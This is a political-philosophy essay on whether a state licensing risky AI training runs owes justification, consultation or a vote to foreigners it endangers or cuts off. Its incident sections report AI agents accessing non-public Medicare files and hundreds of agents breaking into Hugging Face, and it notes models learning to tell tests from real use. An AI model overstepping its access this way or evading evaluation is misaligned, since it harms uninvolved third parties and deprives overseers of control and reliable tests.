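Small risks are a harder case, which Nozick discussed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If people have a right against every risk of harm, nobody may drive a car or fly an aeroplane over a house. But if the right covers only large risks, A's run could kill a thousand people without A having violated anyone's rights. The acceptable level of risk must lie somewhere in between, and it presumably depends on what the risk is for and who benefits.

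The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being allowed to drive. A's citizens may similarly benefit from the laboratories that endanger them, since the laboratories pay taxes and employ people in A. An outsider bears the risk without any benefit if her country has no laboratories and A has barred her from using the finished model.

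Under Hansson's test, A would therefore have reason to share the benefits. But someone still has to judge whether the arrangement is fair enough. People who agree that everyone has a right not to be recklessly endangered can still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million risk is low enough, or whether faster medical research makes up for it. Democracies normally settle such disagreements by argument and voting. A's own citizens can debate risk through parliament even though it is a matter of justice, so A cannot exclude outsiders on that ground without some further reason for treating them differently.

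Living under A's authority may explain why citizens have a vote on risk, but it does less to explain why outsiders with the same stake should have to accept whatever level of risk the citizens choose.

One could also argue that imposing a risk can be a form of subjection. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that it can set back a person's autonomy even if no injury follows, because it takes safe options away from her. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who misses them all has still lost the option of crossing safely. A's run would similarly take safe options away from a billion people. But A is not trying to decide which options they have. It was doubtful that even the June order, which was aimed at foreigners, coerced the users abroad. And if an unintended loss of safety counted as subjection, most pollution would count too.

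### What the victims' own governments can do

The outsiders at risk usually have governments of their own, which can negotiate with A, sue or pass laws. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how well this works. Neither killed anyone, and both happened while OpenAI was developing or testing models, so a law that covered only the release of models would have applied too late to prevent them.

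On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, when it wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard of it nine days later.

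The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor while insisting the matter was serious. But for a time, Australians had lost control of part of a public system without knowing it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and said it would have been better to tell people early, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI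 had not sent its email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon could not speak for the American government, which had left OpenAI free to run such agents.

No court or prosecutor in Australia has held anyone responsible for the breach. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

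On 10 November, however, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which would enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and require companies to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Parliament should receive the standards in 2027.

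So the reply has some merit, since Australians are not helpless and can vote for the people who will write these standards. But their government could act only after learning of the breach from the company responsible. Its power over OpenAI also comes largely from OpenAI's wish to keep selling in Australia. A laboratory that sold nothing there could endanger Australians just as much and ignore the new regulator. The government is encouraging companies to train models in Australia, partly because it believes this would give it more "access and influence" with them. If it is right, countries that host no training have less access to these companies and less influence over them.

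The planned standards also raise a problem for the all-subjected principle. They would impose duties and penalties on American laboratories, whose managers have no vote in Australia. On the coercion account, those managers may be owed a say in rules that protect Australians, even though Australians were owed no say in the American policy that left them exposed.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes allegations that, over roughly two and a half days in July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for others. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five customer datasets but said that other models and applications were unaffected (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026)). The harm therefore fell on the company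 and some of its customers.

Groups and officials inside the United States have tried to hold OpenAI accountable for this. A public-interest law group sued in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General 2026, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified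 (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta had powers over OpenAI that the committee in Sydney lacked. His office subpoenaed the company in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng reports that the company had made only 27 of these cases public, so a foreign government that relied on public statements would have known of about a third of them.

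The complaint also mentions the Australian websites, so Australians may gain from a Californian lawsuit. But they did not elect Bonta, and he can settle the case without asking them.

Governments can also turn to international law. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the state of Washington. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay even though it had not ordered the pollution. This is encouraging for outsiders because the tribunal treated a state as responsible for harm it permits.

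But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe doesn't meet that standard the way a dead tree does, and if proof came only with the catastrophe, it would be too late for the victims' governments to protect them.

### When caution costs lives abroad

Concern for outsiders can also count against restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower frontier development in a September 2026 essay, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter also calls for a slowdown. But a slowdown delays whatever good the models would have done, much of which might have gone to people abroad.

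Suppose A makes its laboratories wait a year for further safety tests, which will halve the risk from the training run. The finished model would have helped doctors with a treatment that saves 5 citizens and 500 outsiders a year.

| | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Train now: from the run | 10 | 1,000 |
| Wait a year: from the run | 5 | 500 |
| Wait a year: for lack of the treatment | 5 | 500 |

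On these figures, the delay prevents exactly as many deaths as it causes. If the tests removed only a tenth of the risk, waiting would prevent 101 deaths and cause 505. If the treatment didn't work, waiting would cause no deaths. In every version where the treatment works, about 99% of the people who die waiting for it are outsiders.

These patients have no claim under the all-subjected principle, because A's order applies to its laboratories, but they do have one under the all-affected principle if gains count as well as losses. A must choose between training now and waiting, so the same billion outsiders have a claim whichever it chooses, and the all-affected principle gives it no reason to prefer caution.

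Does A need as good a justification for delaying a benefit as for imposing a risk? The patient who dies because of the delay loses as much as the person killed by the training run, but many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save her. A defender of the slowdown could say that A kills nobody by waiting and only declines to help.

That description is too generous to A. In a 2010 paper on immigration, the philosopher Michael Huemer imagined a starving man, Marvin, who is going to buy food when a stranger, Sam, forcibly stops him. If Marvin starves, Sam can't say that he merely failed to feed him. A's slowdown is a bit like this, because A is stopping a laboratory that wants to build a model and might have sold it to the patients' hospitals, rather than just refusing to give patients something of its own.

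But suppose the food is coming to Marvin in a lorry that is speeding through a crowd, and Sam stops the lorry. Marvin still goes hungry longer. Sam owes him an explanation, and perhaps some food in the meantime, but Marvin never had a right to make the crowd risk their lives so that he could eat sooner. If the training run really is dangerous, foreign patients are in Marvin's position. They can ask A to weigh their loss honestly, but not to act as if the treatment already belonged to them.

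So an imposed risk does seem to need the stronger justification, as long as A is slowing the run to protect people from it. On the figures in the table, that would favour waiting, even though the numbers of deaths are equal. I doubt any general principle settles how much stronger the case for training now would have to be before A should do it.

A loses this advantage if it has other motives. If it holds back a safe model to keep a commercial lead, that is like stopping the lorry when the road is empty. A then needs to justify the patients' loss much as it would justify a harm.

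The comparison with the crowd is also too simple in one respect, because the people in the street and the people waiting for food may be the same. In the example, outsiders bear nearly all the danger of training and nearly all the harm from waiting. A patient with an incurable disease would probably accept a one-in-a-million risk for a chance at a treatment, but her healthy neighbour might not. When the danger and the benefit both fall mainly abroad, A's citizens are choosing a trade-off for a billion people who could find it too risky or too cautious. This gives outsiders a stronger case for taking part in the decision than they would have if they only stood to lose.

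Large promised benefits warrant suspicion, though, because they may take years to reach poor countries. Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, but most African patients who needed them waited until well into the 2000s. If a new treatment would take ten years to reach a poor country anyway, we can't assume that delaying training by a year would lose the lives that the treatment could save there in a year. A laboratory that opposes a slowdown in the name of foreign patients should be able to say when and how those patients would get the benefits it promises.

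### How little the numbers rest on

A real licensing office would not know that the risk was one in a million. The International AI Safety Report is an assessment by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to permanently escape human control, but were improving in some of the relevant ones, such as working for long periods on their own. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was, and the report gave no agreed probability that A could use in its calculation.

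It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. A therefore can't be confident that a run is safe just because the model passed, or that another year of the same tests would halve the risk.

The incidents at Medicare and Hugging Face, which came after the report, show that agents in development can harm people with no connection to the developer. They don't show that the agents could have stayed beyond control, and it would be a mistake to infer a probability of catastrophe from them.

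According to the report, more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People in those regions might gain a great deal from future models. But they may be the last to receive them, while a global catastrophe would affect them at the same time as everyone else.

Better evidence could change how A ought to decide. If independent testers could show that a certain kind of run carried almost no risk, outsiders would have little to complain about except not seeing the results. If the testers could show that waiting made the run much safer, the patients' complaint would weaken. Records of how quickly earlier models improved medical care in poor countries would also help.

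Evidence alone will not settle who should have a say. Imagine a world court that protects outsiders by stopping every run whose risk exceeds a fixed limit and making A pay for every injury that can be compensated. A alone set the limit at one in a million, though many outsiders would have chosen one in a hundred million. These outsiders still seem to have a complaint, because the limit determines how much danger they live with, and A's citizens have no more at stake in it, person for person, than they do. Foreign patients who wanted a higher limit, so that a treatment would come sooner, could make the same complaint. If outsiders have no such complaint, supporters of the all-subjected principle are right that justice is all A owes them.

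## What a justification to outsiders could consist of

If outsiders are right that A should not have fixed the acceptable risk by itself, A could put this right without a global vote. It could publish its reasons, invite comments from abroad, let foreigners sue, negotiate with their governments or share the decision with them in a joint body. These options are listed roughly from the one that gives outsiders the least control over the rule to the one that gives them the most. How far A has to go depends on whether it owes outsiders a part in the decision or only good reasons for it.

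### Participation or good reasons

Abizadeh requires participation. The best argument for his view is that if a rule needs only reasons that foreigners could accept, A's own officials will normally decide which reasons those are, and they have an interest in approving their own rule. They may also get the facts wrong. An official might think a foreign hospital can switch to another model in a month, when the hospital, if asked, would have told A that its national regulator takes a year to approve a new diagnostic system.

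The view that good reasons are enough works better for people who cannot take part, such as young children or political prisoners. Fifty foreign experts might help A write a rule that still can't be justified to the millions of people they don't speak for. Participation also takes time, and an outsider who takes part may still lose.

The difference between the two views matters most when more than one rule is defensible. A might have respectable reasons for a risk limit of one in a million, and its neighbour might have equally respectable reasons for one in a hundred million. Reasons can't settle which limit to adopt, so somebody has to choose, and participation would give outsiders a part in that choice. It would matter much less who chose if only one rule were defensible.

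In 2013, the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued that states are trustees of humanity as well as of their own peoples, so they should weigh foreigners' interests, hear their views and explain decisions to them, without having to give up the final decision.

The World Trade Organization has applied a similar standard. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles, and four Asian countries complained. In 1998 the organisation's Appellate Body accepted the aim but criticised the procedure. Countries that applied for certification had no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal. The United States had also negotiated seriously with some countries but not others. It changed its procedures, made a serious effort to negotiate and kept the ban, which the Appellate Body upheld in 2001.

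A's condition on foreign laboratories resembles the shrimp rule, since both make access to a market depend on what someone did abroad. A could adopt the same procedures without giving foreigners a vote. Abizadeh would reply that the Americans still wrote the rule themselves, and that a hearing before an official who is free to ignore you gives you no share in power. This seems right, but the hearing still has some value, because an official who must answer an objection in writing can't ignore it as easily.

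### Publishing the rule and its reasons

The EU AI Act opens with 180 recitals that explain its purposes, and the EU published the text in 24 languages. A Brazilian developer can therefore read the EU's reasons in Portuguese, though a Thai developer can't read them in Thai. Publication gives neither of them any influence over the Act, but it lets them find out what the Act requires and criticise the reasons for it.

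The American framework for testing frontier models fails even this undemanding test. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to agree on a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes the order as allowing the government to examine a model for up to 30 days before anyone else received it, after which "trusted partners" could get it early. Officials finished the framework by the start of August and showed it to the companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that American allies outside the process were also left uncertain.

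A voluntary framework may need the same justification as a law, even though the June order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed the export controls on Anthropic and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, although Anthropic had already let the government preview the model. A law firm writing on Mondaq (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be after that. A laboratory that turned down a request for 30 days' access would have good reason to fear a similar letter. The framework also affects people who never agreed to it, because it influences which customers get a model first.

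Protect Democracy, an American non-profit organisation, sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It said it was not asking for classified material. An official had told reporters in August that the government had no duty to "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records were the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cited as the record of its legal authority, and 28 messages telling laboratories which trusted partners could have a model early.

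The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The government might have classified the document later, or the official might have spoken imprecisely. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. As of 6 November, the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

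The government cannot justify the framework, however good it is, to people who don't know what it contains. Immanuel Kant made a related argument in 1795, that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could not survive being made public. An official might say that people would accept the government's reasons if they knew them, but nobody outside can check whether this is true. Suppose a hospital, whether Canadian or American, asks for early access to a model so that it can repair its own software, and gets no reply. It can't tell whether officials refused because of a security risk, favoured someone else or never considered the request.

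Secrecy therefore defeats justification to both citizens and outsiders, but citizens have a better chance of ending it. In November, American voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could demand the framework, whereas the Canadian hospital has no representative to ask for it. Yet the government's choices about access could shape economies and governments abroad, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) points out on Protect Democracy's behalf. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the framework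 even allowed developers to share their models with foreign governments.

There are reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks its main use is to give the American government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. A developer that knew exactly what the tests contained might also prepare its model to pass them. But the government could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, what makes a company eligible to be a trusted partner and how to challenge a refusal, without revealing the test questions. Advocacy groups that wrote to Trump on 9 September conceded that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), which makes their request much harder to refuse than a demand for everything.

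Publishing test results would also help outsiders, especially in countries that can't afford to test frontier models themselves. The small US Commerce Department centre that tests these models has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so foreign users have lost a source of evidence about whether the models they rely on are safe. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, which may make any results the centre publishes in future harder to trust.

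### Taking comments from abroad

BIS will accept comments on the November chip rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, although the rule already applies. Foreigners can comment. A Malaysian data-centre company could explain that it has no lawful way to find out who owns its customers' customers, and BIS might change the rule.

A company would have difficulty making BIS answer its comments. American agencies must normally respond to serious comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of those requirements. The company may also not know whom to persuade. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. Even an excellent comment to BIS might therefore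 never reach the officials who made the decision.

The EU consulted people earlier when it prepared its code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the code, with Yoshua Bengio among those in charge. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part over three drafts, and international observers attended. Objections could still change the text because the consultation took place before the Commission published the final code in July 2025 and before any company signed it.

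The outsiders with the most access were probably American AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the companies had their own workshops with the experts while civil-society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The workshops made some sense, since the companies know how they test their models and the code would be useless if none of them could follow it. But a Kenyan patient whose hospital might use one of those models also has an interest in the code, and she is unlikely to read a long technical draft in English and comment on it.

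Comments take time and expertise to write, so the people who send them are a poor sample of the people a rule affects. A regulator could correct for this a little by paying for translation or by asking hospitals and universities abroad for their views. Publishing the main objections with an answer to each would also help. That would come close to the written reasons in the shrimp case, and people who had not commented could judge the answers too.

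### Letting foreigners sue

A lawsuit is harder to ignore than a comment, because a judge can order the government to respond. Legion's suit over the June order came closest to testing this before the company dropped it. As an American company, Legion could sue in an American court over its own losses, but its Canadian developers would have had a weaker case. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. The Export Control Reform Act also rules out the usual way to challenge an agency's decision in court, which helps explain why Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

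Suing is even harder when the order is secret or private. BIS often imposes a licence requirement by sending a letter to a single company, as it did with Anthropic, and the law firm's analysis on Mondaq says this is becoming more common. If the company prefers to keep quiet and negotiate, its foreign customers may never learn which order to challenge. Protect Democracy makes a similar complaint about the testing framework, writing that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

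A laboratory is better placed in Europe. If the Commission fines it under the AI Act, the laboratory can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, wherever it is headquartered, though the court can also increase the fine. Anyone other than the addressee usually has to show that an EU decision concerns them directly and individually, which would be very difficult for a user in Brazil. So courts mostly hear the people a state gives orders to, and mostly exclude both the targets of those orders and the people who are only affected by them.

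Even a successful suit may not resolve outsiders' main complaint. If Congress passed a law giving Commerce power over remote access to models, Legion's argument would no longer apply and its Canadian developers would be no better off. Unless A's law also gives outsiders rights, a right to sue protects them only from officials who break that law.

### Negotiation between states

The United States and China host most of the leading laboratories, and each could suffer if the other licensed reckless AI development. Reuters reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the Americans also announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Each government has something the other wants, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill. A data-centre company commenting on the chip rule has much less to bargain with.

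But the two countries contain only about a fifth of the world's people. The other four-fifths would have no part in the decisions, though they might benefit if the talks made a catastrophe less likely and might suffer if the two governments agreed to keep the best models for themselves.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states, and companies and civil-society groups can also join. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled the dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. This was a response to a UN advisory body's finding in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main international AI initiatives outside the UN. However, the dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot make binding rules. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security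 Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A small country can therefore tell the United States in Geneva what it thinks of the chip rule, but it can't force the United States to negotiate.

Both kinds of talks are between governments, and some governments do not represent their people. Such a government can still speak for its people when their interests coincide. A dictator presumably doesn't want a runaway model to shut down the country's power stations any more than his subjects do. But their interests can also conflict. Suppose A's ban on serving foreigners keeps a model from a government that would use it to identify dissidents from their writing. That government will object to the ban, but many of its citizens might be glad of it, so A would be wrong to treat the government's objection as theirs.

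A could hear from exiles and human-rights groups, although nobody elected them either. It could also help fund an assembly of people chosen by lottery. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly recruited 100 people from around the world this way to discuss climate change. A similar group, including people from countries without free elections, could discuss how much risk from AI training is acceptable. The group would have no power over A, and some members might be afraid to speak honestly, but a lottery makes it harder for a government to choose who speaks for its people.

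### Shared bodies with votes

The AI Act is itself an example of sharing a decision, if we consider the member states separately rather than the EU as a whole. Without it, France could have made a law for AI laboratories that changed what Portuguese users got, and the Portuguese would have had no vote. Instead, both countries elect members of the European Parliament and vote in the Council, where a law normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Portugal can lose such a vote, but it will have taken part and will also vote on other laws, which answers much of Miller's worry about one-off electorates.

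Norway is not a member of the EU, but under a treaty it applies most of the EU's market rules without having a vote on them. Norwegians chose this arrangement and could leave it, as Andrić would point out, so their complaint is weaker than that of someone A cuts off without asking. It is still odd that Norway follows so much EU law but has less say in it than Malta, a small member state.

A worldwide body would also have to decide how to weight votes. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would give a great deal of power to governments that hold no free elections, and weighting them by stake would require someone to measure the stakes. No international body now votes on whether a frontier laboratory may start a training run, and none could unless the states that host the laboratories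 agreed.

Such a body might also be slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act did not come into force until August 2024. Legislators were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered. A smaller body with a narrow task, such as setting one compute limit, could presumably move faster.

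### Does AI need more democracy of its own?

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that people who write about AI governance focus too much on good outcomes. In their view, global AI governance also needs political legitimacy, which requires at least a minimum of democracy, and much existing governance lacks it. In another article that year, they said that technology companies may make AI governance more transparent and accountable but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. On this view, the laboratories' agreement to the White House framework does nothing to make it legitimate for anyone else.

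Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors pointed out in 2023 that "democratising AI" can mean letting more people use it, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, or sharing control over it. These goals can conflict. A laboratory that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download lets people everywhere use it, but makes an irreversible decision about everyone's safety alone. Similarly, lifting A's ban would let foreign users use the model again without giving them any control over whether A reimposed the ban.

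In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for wider participation in AI governance. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. He also argues that new participatory bodies would duplicate existing democratic institutions, use resources in ways that create new injustices, and be a poor remedy for the injustices that worry their supporters. Attending meetings about every algorithm would leave citizens less time for other things, and those with the most free time are not those who most need a hearing. He would rather make existing agencies work more democratically.

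The charge of duplication is convincing when people want a new assembly to oversee their own government's use of AI. It is much weaker when outsiders want one, because the existing institutions leave them out. His worry about resources still applies to outsiders, as the consultation on the European code suggests. His own remedy could also help them. If A's licensing office had to publish its reasons and answer objections from anyone, foreigners would gain a good deal without a new body, but they would still have no say in choosing between two defensible limits.

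A 2026 proposal treats legitimacy in AI governance as recognition by an audience. The idea goes back at least to the sociologist Max Weber, who studied why people accept an authority as rightful and left aside whether they should. This approach draws attention to whom a regulator is trying to convince. For the White House framework, that audience seems to have been the companies, whose cooperation the government needed. A regulator can also measure recognition, for instance by asking people in Malaysia and Singapore what they think of the chip rule.

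But people can recognise an authority because it has misled them, or because they have never heard of the alternatives. If A kept its accidents secret, foreign publics might be content with its licences. The idea of an audience also does not settle whose recognition counts if American voters accept a rule that most Malaysians reject. This proposal therefore still needs an answer to the boundary problem.

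### When a state cannot explain itself first

Nobody can consult people around the world in 90 minutes. If Commerce thought that Fable 5 was about to help criminals attack hospitals, it could hardly have waited for comments from abroad. Announcing a rule in advance may also defeat its purpose. If BIS had proposed its chip rule and waited a year, buyers could have stockpiled chips in the meantime.

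Courts have dealt with this problem before. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed as a suspected supporter of terrorism. He sued, and in 2008 the Court of Justice ruled in his favour. It accepted that the EU could not warn him beforehand, since he might have moved his money, but held that the EU should still have told him its grounds when it froze the assets or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could defend himself.

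By this standard, Commerce could have imposed the June order without notice, but should have explained within days why it treated a Canadian like a suspected spy. The case for making the chip rule effective immediately is weaker. National Law Review called the rule "long-awaited", so the buyers most likely to stockpile chips may already have done so. BIS could perhaps also have consulted the Malaysian and Singaporean governments in confidence.

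A state that promises to explain later may never do so, and one protection against this is a time limit. A could let its licensing office cut foreigners off at once, but make the order lapse after 60 days unless the office publishes its reasons and answers objections from abroad. This would not help much if A issued a new emergency order for every new model. Protect Democracy argues that disclosure of the American framework can come too late because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may bring another secret decision. The government could complete two 30-day reviews in the time BIS allows for comments on the chip rule.

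Secrecy is a harder excuse to judge than urgency, because it may never end. Sometimes a third party can look at the evidence instead. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for someone who can't see it. A might show its evidence to inspectors from allied countries and let them report whether the danger was real. That could reassure the Canadian hospital, but probably not a Chinese one, since A would be unlikely to admit inspectors the Chinese government trusted.

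Governments can also exaggerate how much they need to hide. Within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on it, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy cites this as evidence that safety work benefits from prompt disclosure. Describing a past attack is usually safer than revealing what a government will test for next, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes it hard to believe that nothing in a seven-page framework could be safe to publish.

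Explaining afterwards also suits some decisions better than others. If A wrongly cuts off a hospital for two weeks, it can restore the service, apologise and pay compensation, but if it wrongly licenses a run that kills people, it can never explain its decision to them. So urgency is a better excuse for putting off the explanation of a short ban than of a dangerous licence, unless the delay itself would kill someone.
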